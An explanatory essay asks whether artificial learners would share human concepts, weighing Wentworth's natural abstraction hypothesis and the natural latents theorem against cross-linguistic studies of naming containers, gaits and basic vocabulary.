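# What human agreement and disagreement about categories imply for convergence among artificial learners

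## The argument from human agreement to concepts shared by any learner

A concept is an internal representation that a learner uses to group things and draw inferences about them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether a machine that learned about the world for itself would end up with the concepts that people have. Several of them think it largely would, and part of their evidence is that people agree about a great many categories and can talk to one another about them. This suggests that the categories reflect something in the world that other capable learners would find too.

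People also disagree about categories. Trades develop concepts that outsiders struggle to follow, and some ancient cultures had no concept of the number zero. Anyone who draws conclusions about machines from human agreement also has to account for this disagreement. Here, a "learner" is anything that forms categories from experience, whether a person, an animal or an artificial system. Learners converge when they independently arrive at concepts that can be translated into one another.

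### Words, categories and concepts

The word "cat" is a sound or a string of letters, and French speakers use a different one, *chat*, for the same animals. The category is the set of all cats, including those nobody has ever seen. The concept is what lets a person tell cats from small dogs and expect cats to have claws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views of what a concept is: a mental representation, an ability (to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of the word. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations. That view suits a comparison between very different learners, since a creature without language can still have representations.

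A learner can have a concept without having a word for it. A dog that chases cats has no word for them, and English speakers can think about nocturnal animals that live in trees, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though English has no single word for the group. A gap in a language's vocabulary therefore does not prove a gap in its speakers' thinking. Two people who use the same word may also group things differently. Convergence depends on whether one learner's concepts translate into another's, and it does not require identical internal machinery. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the same encyclopedia, holds that one concept can receive different mental representations in different individuals.

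### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If machines learned human concepts by default, that problem would become much simpler, because people care about things like trees and other people and not about arrangements of particles. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he split the idea into three claims:

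- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

His example of abstractability is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows with each collision, until an observer knows nothing about their exact positions and speeds. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and only these quantities remain useful for prediction. They also appear in the gas law.

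One of these claims can fail while another holds, so evidence for one need not support another. The world might abstract well even if people use summaries that suit only their own bodies, or people might use good summaries that other minds have no reason to prefer. A summary in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a follow-up test in which Wentworth built a network of randomly connected variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information they shared had only about three to ten dimensions. This supports abstractability but has little bearing on human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

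In the same discussion, John Maxwell distinguished a weaker and a stronger version of the hypothesis. In the weaker, "useful" version, a limited set of summaries of the world are good for prediction, and different learners may use different ones. In the stronger, "unique" version, there is one natural set, which people and machines would share. Maxwell accepted only the useful version. He thought that the existence of rival schools within a science was evidence against the unique one.

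Wentworth's position lies between these. He conceded that needs and experience affect which concepts a learner has. For example, a tribe on an equatorial island will probably never use the concept of snow, and an alien who observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of trees. But he expected the set of available concepts to be discrete. A mind either uses the concept of a tree or does not, and no natural concept lies arbitrarily close to *tree* without being *tree*. On this account, a learner's values affect which of the available concepts it uses, but not which concepts are available.

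The claim that concepts are discrete is the part of the hypothesis that human disagreement can test. The hypothesis is compatible with a people having no concept of snow, or several finer ones. It would be harder to reconcile with two peoples who both sort the same objects by feel but draw their boundaries in slightly different places. Wentworth allowed that different learners would find slightly different clusters in the same data, and he set no limit on how different they could be, so a defender of the hypothesis could accommodate some disagreement of this kind.

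Another commenter raised a difficulty that seems to deserve more attention than it got. If a summary is small enough for a learner to hold in full, the learner's values don't affect its content. But the full summary is often too large, and which parts the learner should keep then depends on what it wants, much as the best way to shrink a photograph depends on whether the viewer cares about the faces or the background. Wentworth's partial answer was that people can refer to a summary without holding all of it, as they do when they talk about the DNA that trees have in common. This explains how two people can mean the same thing by "tree" while knowing little about trees, but not which features a mind with limited memory will use to sort them.

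### Natural latents and the translation theorem

Wentworth hoped to prove the convergence claim mathematically. The obstacle, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions yet have entirely different internal parts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions under which the internal parts must still correspond.

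They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models contain observables, X1 and X2, which the agents measure, and latent variables, each written Λ, which are hidden quantities that explain the measurements. The argument has three conditions.

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
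- Mediation: once an agent knows Λ, learning X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable is enough by itself to work out Λ. There are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk give no information about those in a distant chunk.

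The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the observables and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Bob's is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so translation works in both directions.

Because Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, it accounts for everything they have in common. That includes any quantity Alice can compute from X1 alone and also from X2 alone, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially explains any connection between X1 and X2, or he could likewise choose X2. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers in both cases, Alice needs a latent that can be computed from each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

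Exact natural latents are rare in practice, but the theorem also covers approximate ones. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first (a fair coin flip has one bit). The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

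### A world of three coin flips

A smaller example shows what the theorem achieves and its limits. Let S, a and b be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. Alice and Bob both see the readings X1 = (S, a) and X2 = (S, b).

S is a natural latent here. Each reading contains S, so redundancy holds. Given S, the first reading adds only a and the second adds only b, and these are independent, so mediation holds. Suppose Bob's model instead uses the pair (S, a) as its latent. Alice's concept still translates into his terms, since he can drop the a, but his doesn't translate into hers because S carries no information about a. If Bob also adopted a natural latent, it could only be S, perhaps with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

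Carol lives in the same world, but her sensors register only a and b, which are independent of each other. The only latent that meets both conditions for her is a constant, which is no concept at all. She can watch a million rounds and still give S a probability of one half in each. The theorem requires agreement on a pair of observables that Carol does not have, so her case does not contradict it.

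One of Dana's sensors registers a, and the other registers whether S and a differ. Together these readings determine S. For example, if a is 1 and the two differ, S must be 0. But each reading is a fair coin flip independent of the other, so again only a constant qualifies as a natural latent. S does not qualify, even though Dana can compute it, because her sensors divide the information differently.

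Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents agree on some way to divide the world into separate observables. The agents need to agree on only one pair of observables, so the theorem applies to two learners with partly different senses wherever those senses overlap. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth wrote that he was usually also willing to assume a shared notion of which things are near each other in space and time. That assumption is reasonable for two robots in the same room, but less obviously so for a system that has only read text.

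In a small test in the same essay, Wentworth and Lorell ran a clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. The two runs produced nearly the same groups. A flower's label from one run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing its label from the other run left only 0.22 bits of that uncertain. But both runs used the same algorithm, the same flowers and the same four measurements of petals and sepals, so the test leaves out the differences between learners that matter most for convergence.

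Other mathematical work on the question also assumes that learners share something. As *Elementary Condensation* paraphrases it, Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation aims to show that any two agents who carve up some data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that this theory assumes agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026), Wentworth tried to combine two different near-shortest descriptions of the same data into a third that draws on both, and he reported partial mathematics but no finished theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether models with identical predictions must translate into one another. Proofs cannot settle how often learners with different senses would satisfy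 the conditions, because that is an empirical question.

### Why human agreement counts as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell support the idea that convergence is normal with three observations: people understand one another, neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and different networks resemble each other internally. On the first, they note that language works at all and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They cite no developmental studies for the claim about babies and treat it as common knowledge.

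*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* contains the fuller argument. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains one million bits, and any way of dividing all possible scenes into two groups could be the meaning of a new word. There are then 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible meanings. A labeled example, "cat" or "not a cat", supplies at most one bit, so the child would need around 2^1,000,000 examples to identify the meaning, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Ten labeled examples can single out one meaning from at most 1,024 equally likely ones, so a child who succeeds after ten must have ruled out almost all the other meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that children first sort their experience into clusters and can then attach a word to each cluster from a single example.

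This implies that children do most of the sorting before they learn the word, but not that the structure of the world determines how they sort. In a comment on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, one reader objected that the set of possible meanings could be immense so long as children and adults share similar priors, meaning the expectations a learner has before seeing any evidence. This is a good objection, because the arithmetic limits how surprising the right meaning can be to the child, not how many meanings are possible. If human brains all come with the same odd preferences, a child will guess the odd meaning her parents have in mind, but a machine without those preferences may guess something else. The commenter also observed that people spend their childhoods learning to be understood and could not survive without it, so some of the agreement may come from upbringing.

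The argument also doesn't need people to agree completely. Wentworth and Lorell claim that children get a new word "basically" right. Two people can both do that and still disagree about unusual cases, which show where each of them draws the category's boundary.

### Four sources of agreement

At least four things, then, could lead people to agree about a category.

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires human agreement about categories to come from the world. The division between cats and dogs is world-driven in this sense. Cats and dogs differ in skull, gait, voice and genes, and these differences go together, so many kinds of learner could discover the division from different features.

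Biology is hard to rule out as an explanation for human agreement about categories. A category is biology-driven when people agree on it because they share senses, bodies and inborn dispositions. Every human society shares these, so surveying more societies does little to separate the influence of the brain from that of the world. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contrasted trees with justice. The concept of a tree plausibly depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts that evolved along one particular path, and a mind without that ancestry would have no reason to reproduce those instincts.

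The boundary of a need-driven category also depends on what the learner wants to do. In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island off to the side of their route and follow its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Sotala concluded that concepts depend heavily on the task and the tools. His example can't quite establish that, because Polynesian and Western sailors had different traditions as well as different tools.

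Those traditions belong to the remaining source, shared history. A category is convention-driven when a community's history and practice fix its boundary. Communities also inherit categories from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbors, so two villages that got a category from the same place provide only one piece of evidence for it. The same caution applies to machines. Maxwell pointed out that training a system on pictures with English captions encourages it to learn the abstractions of English, because they help it predict the captions. Its agreement with English speakers would then reveal little about what it would have learned without the captions.

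Human agreement about categories supports a conclusion about learners in general only if people agree because of how the world is. If they agree because of shared biology, the conclusion applies only to machines with similar senses and built-in expectations, and if because of shared needs, only to machines with similar goals. If they agree because of shared history, it applies to anything that has learned from people.

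In ordinary life the four sources occur together, so separating them takes unusual comparisons. When speakers of three languages name the same sixty bottles and jars, the objects stay fixed while the linguistic history changes. Newborns have human brains but almost no experience, and people born blind grow up among sighted speakers without one of the main human senses. An animal with a different brain and no language can learn to sort the same photographs as a person. When someone sorts her belongings once to choose what to sell at a yard sale and once to choose what to save from a fire, only the goal changes. An experimenter can choose an artificial learner's senses, training data and goal separately, which is not possible with any human population.

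## Sixty containers named and sorted in three languages

Bottles and jars are useful for studying disagreement about categories because people in many countries handle nearly the same ones. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman, Gennari and colleagues (1999) showed photographs of the same sixty household containers to speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinean Spanish, languages with different histories. The participants sorted the photographs by similarity and then named each object.

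The researchers used three kinds of sorting. In the physical sort, participants considered properties such as shape and material. In the functional sort they considered how the containers work, and in the overall sort they considered everything about them. Participants sorted the containers before naming them, so the naming task could not have influenced the sorting.

### Names and piles

The researchers defined an object's dominant name as the noun speakers used for it most often. The sixty objects had seven dominant names in English, five in Chinese and fifteen in Spanish. English speakers called nineteen of them jars, sixteen bottles and fifteen containers, and divided the remaining ten among "can", "jug", "tube" and "box". Chinese speakers called forty of them *ping*. The largest Spanish group was *frasco*, with twenty-eight objects, and many of the other Spanish names covered only one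 or two.

The researchers compared pairs of objects to measure how well the groupings match, which counting names can't show. Sixty objects form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. In the sorting task, a pair's score is the number of participants who put both objects in the same pile. In the naming task, a pair scores highly if speakers used the same names for both objects in similar proportions. Each language group has a list of 1,770 scores for each task, and a correlation measures how closely two groups' lists agree. The correlation is 1 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if one list doesn't help predict the other.

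An invented example with four objects and ten people in each group shows the calculation. To keep it simple, everyone in a group uses the same names.

| Pair | Americans who pile them together | Chinese who pile them together | Same name in English | Same name in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 8 | yes | yes |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| A and D | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | no | yes |
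| B and D | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| C and D | 8 | 9 | yes | no |

The two sorting columns have a correlation of about .96, while the naming columns, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, have a correlation of exactly 0. The languages differ only over C, which English groups with D and Chinese groups with A and B. If Chinese speakers changed the name of C to match D, the naming correlation would rise to 1. One object matters far less among sixty, but the example shows that people can see nearly the same similarities and still have very different naming scores.

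Malt and colleagues found that the language groups agreed less on the containers' names than on their overall similarity. Correlations between pairs of groups ranged from .35 to .55 for naming and from .91 to .94 for overall similarity. Functional sorting produced less agreement than overall similarity, with a correlation as low as .55.

### Finer words or different boundaries

Some of the disagreement in naming could arise because languages have different numbers of words for containers. A language with one name for all jars and bottles makes fewer distinctions than English, but it need not make any that English lacks. Translating from English into that language would be easy, just as a speaker who knows about spaniels can always say "dog", so this kind of disagreement counts only mildly against convergence.

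If we use only the dominant names, 409 of the 1,770 pairs share a name in English and 841 do in Chinese. Even if every pair with a shared English name also had a shared Chinese name, the correlation between the two languages would be only about .58, because so many pairs would share a name in Chinese alone. A naming correlation of .55 between English and Chinese speakers would therefore be compatible with groupings that mostly fit inside one another. This limit is only a rough guide to the published figures, which take into account all the names that speakers gave an object.

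The same explanation doesn't work for English and Spanish. In Spanish 418 pairs share a dominant name, almost the same number as in English, so the correlation could have reached about .99 if one language's categories fitted inside the other's. It was .55 at most. English and Spanish speakers must have drawn many of the category boundaries in different places.

Furniture is a simpler example of categories that cut across each other. English separates chairs from sofas by how many people they seat, while Chinese separates hard seats, *yizi*, from upholstered ones. An upholstered armchair therefore belongs with the wooden chair in English and with the sofa in Chinese. Neither language makes finer distinctions here, and no single Chinese word corresponds to "chair". A Chinese speaker can still express the English category, but only by describing it in terms of the number of sitters and the other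 features of a chair.

### Chaining, convention and pre-emption

Malt and colleagues offered three mechanisms that could separate names from similarity.

In chaining, speakers extend a name from one object to a similar one, and from that to another, until the last object has little in common with the first. English speakers could have extended "bottle" from a glass wine bottle to a plastic drink bottle, then to a plastic shampoo bottle, and finally to a squat pill bottle, which looks more like a small jar than a wine bottle. The name an object gets depends on which objects speakers encountered first and what they already called the most similar ones. Two communities that perceive similarity in the same way can build different chains if they encounter the same objects in a different order.

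An object can have a name by convention even when other names would suit it as well or better. Americans call a small drink carton with a straw a "juice box", and children learn the name because everyone else uses it. A manufacturer's choice of name can become the one a whole country uses.

Pre-emption occurs when an established name for an object keeps another name from spreading to it. Argentineans call a baby's bottle a *mamadera*, so they have no need to call it a *botella*, even though it resembles one. English has no common single word for this object, and speakers call it a kind of bottle. The extra word thus changes which objects the neighboring word covers.

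All three mechanisms make a category depend on convention. But the study recorded container names at only one time and did not trace their history. *Historical Semantic Chaining and Efficient Communication* (Xu, Regier and Malt, 2016) looked for signs of that history by applying computational models to the container naming and sorting data. It found evidence of chaining, and also that the naming systems were close to the best possible at letting a listener work out which object a speaker means. This limits how arbitrary the names can be. Many systems would work, and history may determine which one a language has, but a language that gave the same name to random objects would communicate poorly, and none of the three languages did so.

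Children's learning also points to convention. In *Object Naming and Later Lexical Development*, Ameel, Malt and Storms (2008) asked Dutch-speaking children aged five to fourteen to name household objects. The children's naming approached that of adults only gradually. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that children sort their experience into clusters before they learn the words. Five-year-olds already know what a bottle is, but if the boundary of "bottle" followed such a cluster, they should not need several more years to learn where it lies.

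### Whether the speakers share concepts

The sorting results partly support the view that the three groups have the same concepts and only label them differently. The groups' piles differed less than their names did. If Chinese speakers thought of all forty *ping* as much alike, and English speakers thought of jars and bottles as two separate kinds, the piles should have differed about as much as the names.

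However, the groups shared a sense of which objects are similar, not necessarily the same concepts. A concept also needs a boundary between the objects it includes and those it excludes, and the same similarities are compatible with many boundaries. The study is therefore good evidence that the groups share a sense of which containers are similar. It is weaker evidence that English and Chinese speakers share a concept of a jar, or have any concept whose boundary is independent of the word.

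The correlations also describe groups, and individuals may agree much less. If half of the Americans and half of the Chinese participants sorted mainly by material, and the rest sorted by shape, the totals for the two groups would match perfectly, although two people chosen at random would often make quite different piles. Many of the 1,770 pairs are easy to judge. Almost anyone would put a drink can and a baby's bottle in separate piles, and thousands of such judgments can produce a high correlation even if people disagree about objects near the boundary between categories.

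All the participants were students, and all of them knew mass-produced goods. Students in the United States, China and Argentina have spent years opening jars and squeezing shampoo bottles, so similar experience could have produced similar piles. A person who had only used gourds and clay pots might pay attention to other features. The study varied language while leaving much of material culture fixed, and it can't show what someone from outside that culture would do. (Narrow samples are a problem for many claims about universal categories.)

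People rarely sort photographs of containers by overall similarity, and asking them to do so may also encourage everyone to rely on what is visible. This would explain some of the agreement without any shared concepts beyond those needed to see shape, size and material. All the participants were human, so even a perfect correlation would leave open whether the similarities are in the containers or in human vision.

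The functional sorts make this worry more serious. For at least one pair of groups, the correlation for function was only .55, no higher than the highest correlation for naming. The groups may think about function differently, or the instructions may have been harder to interpret. A shampoo bottle holds a liquid, dispenses it when squeezed and belongs in a bathroom, and a participant could reasonably sort by any of these. If people within each group chose differently, their totals would be noisier and the correlation between groups would fall. In either case, the evidence for shared concepts is strongest for what a photograph shows and weakest for what an object is for. Studies of things that people group for a particular goal show that purpose matters a good deal to everyday categories.

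### Two languages in one speaker

If words were only labels on shared concepts, a bilingual person could keep two sets of labels. In *How Bilinguals Solve the Naming Problem*, Ameel, Storms, Malt and colleagues (2005) tested this by asking Belgians to name pictures of household containers and dishes. Some participants spoke mainly Dutch, some mainly French, and others had grown up with both languages. The researchers compared two hypotheses. The two-pattern hypothesis is that bilinguals name objects in each language just as its monolingual speakers do. The strong one-pattern hypothesis is that bilinguals merge the two systems completely, so that every Dutch category has a French one with the same members.

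The bilinguals named the containers more similarly in Dutch and French than the two monolingual groups did, but their two naming systems did not merge entirely. Two sets of category boundaries in the same mind evidently affect each other, which would be strange if names had no connection with how people group things. The result also shows that agreement can increase for reasons other than the objects themselves. Everyone named the same containers, and the bilinguals' two systems were closer because the same people used both.

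Storms, Ameel and Malt (2015) compared monolingual and bilingual children and concluded that the bilinguals' two naming patterns become more similar with age. A commentary that shares their main title, *Development of cross-language lexical influence* (2017), concluded instead that the patterns diverge once the analysis allows for younger children's smaller vocabularies and more variable naming. Variability matters because inconsistent answers lower any correlation, so a child whose Dutch and French names vary from one attempt to the next will seem to have two unrelated systems. As the child becomes more consistent, the correlation can rise even if the underlying boundaries are moving apart. Noisy artificial learners may likewise look more different from each other than they are.

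Mandarin also has classifiers, words that speakers must use between a number and a noun. The classifier *tiao* goes with many long and flexible things, including ropes, rivers, snakes and fish. Classifiers thus group objects in a second way, which often cuts across the grouping by noun. In *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, Saalbach and Imai (2007) compared speakers of Mandarin with speakers of German, which has no such system. The Mandarin speakers judged two objects somewhat more similar if they took the same classifier. But sharing a classifier had a small effect compared with being the same kind of thing, such as two animals, or occurring together in everyday life. Lifelong practice with classifiers therefore seems to change similarity judgments only slightly. This fits the container results, where speakers of different languages differed greatly in naming but only a little in overall sorting.

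### Walking, running and breaks in the world

Containers vary continuously. A manufacturer can make a neck of any width between a wine bottle's and a jam jar's, and shops sell many containers in between. People who gradually speed up, by contrast, switch from walking to running without passing smoothly through gaits halfway between. A walker always has at least one foot on the ground and swings over each leg like an upside-down pendulum, while a runner bounces from leg to leg and spends part of each stride in the air.

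In *Talking About Walking* (2008), Malt, Gennari, Imai and colleagues filmed a person on a treadmill at different speeds and slopes, and asked speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese to name the movements. In all four languages, the names changed where the gait changed from walking to running. Spanish speakers, for instance, switched from *caminar* to *correr*, and Japanese speakers from *aruku* to *hashiru*. The names could have changed at some other speed, or at a different speed in each language, just as the boundaries between names for bottles and jars differ across languages.

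The study is stronger evidence for a world-driven category than agreement about names alone, because biomechanics researchers can measure the change of gait without asking anyone what it is called. They therefore know in advance where the break is and can check whether the names match it. Without such a measurement, the claim that people agree where the world has a break would be circular, because their agreement would be the only sign of the break.

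Several features change together at the transition, including how the feet contact the ground and how the body's weight moves. The naming data don't show which of these features speakers rely on. Because the features change together, convergence is easier. One learner could attend to the feet and another to the movement of the body's weight, and both would find the same boundary, as with cats and dogs.

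The study leaves open two alternatives to a world-driven boundary. All the speakers had human bodies and had felt the difference between walking and running, so the category may be partly biology-driven. A learner with a camera and no legs could detect the change of gait, but the study can't show that it would treat that change as more important than a change of speed. English, Dutch and Spanish also descend from a common ancestor and may have inherited the boundary from it, and Japanese is the only one of the four languages outside that family.

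Languages also agree less about finer distinctions among gaits. In a later study, Malt and colleagues (2014) compared names for 36 kinds of human locomotion in the same four languages. The naming patterns had much in common, and physical similarities among the movements accounted for most of what they shared. The languages differed mainly in how many distinctions they named, which is the milder kind of disagreement, in which one language's categories can fit inside another's. After considering other domains as well, they concluded that the truth probably lies between universal categories and unlimited variation. They mention that languages tend to distinguish walking from running and arms from torsos.

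Verbs for cutting and breaking show a similar mixture across many more languages. For *The Cross-Linguistic Categorization of Everyday Events* (2008), Majid, Boster and Bowerman collected descriptions of 61 short films from speakers of 28 languages. The most important distinction the languages shared was how predictable the place of separation is. It is much easier to predict when a person slices a carrot with a knife than when a person smashes a plate with a hammer. But predictability is a matter of degree, and the languages differed more in how many verbs they had and where along this dimension the boundaries between verbs fell.

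A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept nearly all of this. Wentworth expected the available concepts to be discrete, and perhaps "bottle" is not one of them. The natural abstractions here might be rigidity, volume and the width of an opening, which each language combines into its own categories. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens one argument for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell took people's success in understanding one another as a sign that they share natural concepts. But Argentineans understand one another when they talk about a *frasco*, as Americans do when they talk about a bottle, although the two categories have different boundaries. Successful communication within a community therefore can't show that a boundary comes from the world. Finding out how common such differences are requires comparisons across dozens of languages.

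The participants in the container study spoke different languages, but they judged the same objects, had the same human senses and shared much of their experience. Similar learners can therefore converge on which things are alike without converging on where one category ends. The gait study suggests that boundaries are more likely to match where several features change abruptly together.

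## Word meanings compared across dozens of languages

The container study covered three languages and one kind of household object. To compare dozens of languages, researchers have relied on existing records, mainly bilingual dictionaries and large collections of text. A study of dictionaries found little sign that a people's culture or surroundings affect how word meanings relate to one another, while studies of text found clear signs that they do.

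### Meanings that share a word

In Lakhota, a language spoken mainly in North and South Dakota, the word *wí* can mean "sun", "moon" or "month". English has a separate word for each. Linguists call it colexification when a language uses one word form for two meanings that other languages express with different words. A single case may be an accident of history, but if many unrelated languages use one word for the same two meanings, people probably find those meanings closely related.

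Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, used this idea to map 22 meanings in 81 languages. They chose meanings such as star, lake, salt and night from the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary, all concerning the sky, the landscape, natural substances or time. How well people know such things depends on where they live, so a network that stayed the same everywhere would be good evidence for universal concepts. They also picked languages from many families and regions, so that any agreement was less likely to come from a recent common ancestor.

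To build the network, the researchers looked up every word for each meaning in each language, translated each word back, and recorded its other meanings. Two meanings are linked if one word covers both, and each additional word that covers both strengthens the link. In Lakhota, *wí* links the sun to the moon and the month, while a second word for the sun, *áŋpawí*, has no other meaning and adds no links. In Coast Tsimshian, a language of British Columbia and Alaska, a word for the sun also means heat. Japanese links the sun to divinity and time, and !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links it to thirst and daytime.

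The combined data from the 81 languages produced three clusters. One contains water and related things such as rivers, lakes and the sea, another contains stones and mountains, and the third is a looser collection of earth, sky and units of time. The clusters have very few links between them, and these come only from rare words. For example, a word for a mountain in Kisi and a word for a lake in Wintu can each also mean a holy place.

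The meanings with the most links also tend to be the same across languages. Youn and colleagues predicted the number of links for a meaning S in a language L fairly well with the formula n(S, L) = n(S) × n(L) / N. Here n(S) is the meaning's total number of links across all the languages, n(L) is the language's total across all the meanings, and N is the overall total. If earth accounts for a tenth of all links, a language with 30 links should have about three for earth. The sun, the moon and ashes didn't fit the formula. The moon can be linked to few other meanings, but one of those links is extremely common. Itelmen, a language of Kamchatka, has only one link in the data, between the moon and the month.

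The meanings "moon" and "month" share a word because people measured months by the moon, not because anyone thinks a month is a kind of moon. A link in the network therefore shows that people connect two things, but not that they put them in the same category. This makes the network more relevant to how concepts relate to one another than to where their boundaries lie. The researchers also took the 22 meanings as given. They worked from dictionaries that translate into English, Spanish, French, German or Russian, and such dictionaries describe a language's words using distinctions that Europeans already make.

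### What the Americas and Oceania have in common

To test whether the network depends on culture or environment, Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by region, by climate, by whether their speakers live inland or on a coast, and by whether they have a literary tradition. They built a network for each group and converted it into a tree that joins the most closely related meanings first.

They compared two trees by taking the meanings three at a time. For example, each tree shows which two of the sea, salt and the sun are most closely related. (In every group, these were the sea and salt.) The 22 meanings form 22 × 21 × 20 / 6 = 1,540 such triplets, and the triplet distance is the fraction of them on which the two trees differ.

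The tree for the 29 languages of the Americas and the tree for the 15 languages of Oceania disagreed on about 860 triplets and agreed on about 680, which gives a triplet distance of 0.56. The researchers interpreted this distance using two bootstrap tests, which compare a result with many randomly generated ones.

The first test shuffles the meanings on the trees. Each triplet has three possible closest pairs, so two unrelated trees should agree on about a third of the triplets and have a distance of about 0.67. The real distance between the trees for the Americas and Oceania was 0.56, at the very low end of the shuffled results, so the languages of the two regions have some structure in common. Another measure gave an even clearer result. Each branch of a tree splits the meanings into two sets, and this measure counts the splits found in only one of the two trees. For most pairs of groups,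 the real trees were closer than in any of 1,000 shuffles.

The second test compares random groups of 29 and 15 languages drawn from the whole sample, regardless of geography. The observed distance of 0.56 was well within the range of distances between these random groups, so the languages of the Americas and Oceania differed no more than two random groups of those sizes might.

The evidence that the groups share some structure is overwhelming, but Youn and colleagues went further and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that the groups share a large amount. The two trees agreed on 44 percent of the triplets, when chance alone would produce 33 percent, which is about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The true overlap is probably larger, since a tree based on 15 languages contains a lot of noise.

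The same noise limits what the second test can show. If random groups often disagree on about half of the triplets, culture or geography would need a large effect to stand out. The test's failure to find an effect of culture is therefore compatible with a moderate effect as well as none.

Youn and colleagues (2015) made a stronger claim in a preprint of the same paper, which used the same 22 meanings and 81 languages and reported the same distance of 0.56. They concluded that the structure was "primarily due to universal features of human cognition and language use" and that culture and environment had no significant influence. For the published version, they added a third way of comparing the networks, set a stricter threshold because they had made eleven comparisons, and mentioned rare exceptions. They also concluded only that the effects of culture and environment are too weak for their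 data to establish, which fits the tests better, although their summary still calls the structure universal.

### Comparing how people use words

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages using word embeddings rather than dictionary senses. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the contexts they appear in, so words used in similar contexts, such as "Monday" and "Thursday", get similar lists. The researchers used a separate set of embeddings for each language, learned from that language's Wikipedia.

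Semantic alignment is how closely a word and its translation match in their relations to other words. To measure it, Thompson and colleagues found a word's 100 nearest neighbors in one language, counting only neighbors they could translate into the other. They then correlated the word's similarity to each neighbor with the similarity between their translations. They repeated this starting from the other language and averaged the two correlations.

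"Beautiful" and the French *beau* align poorly. The nearest neighbors of "beautiful" include "colorful" (with a similarity of .55), "love" (.53) and "delicate" (.51). Their French translations are much further from *beau*: *multicolore* (.22), *aimer* (.32) and *fin* (.20). The French words for "rich" and "sad", however, are about as close to *beau* as the English words are to "beautiful". The order of the neighbors therefore differs between the two languages, which lowers the correlation. If all the French similarities were .30 lower than the English ones, the correlation would still be 1.

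In the other direction, the nearest neighbors of *beau* include *frère* (brother), *père* (father), *joli* (pretty) and *oncle* (uncle). The corresponding English words are further apart, by .42 for "brother" and "beautiful" and by .32 for "father" and "beautiful". French speakers use *beau* to form words for in-laws, such as *beau-frère* (brother-in-law), and *beau* is only the masculine form of the adjective. Another neighbor, *son*, entered the comparison as the noun "sound", although in French text it usually means "his" or "her". Much of the misalignment may therefore come from French compounds and grammar rather than from what French speakers find beautiful. But when Thompson and colleagues repeated their analysis on text with words reduced to their dictionary forms, the results correlated strongly with the original ones, so grammatical endings probably don't explain the overall pattern,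 even if they distort some words.

### Which meanings align best

Averaged over all the pairs of languages, the scores of individual words varied widely.

| Word | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | .49 to .84 |
| food | .42 |
| wind | .38 |
| dog | .37 |
| sad | .32 |
| water | .28 |
| move | .14 |
| branch | .12 |
| feather | .12 |

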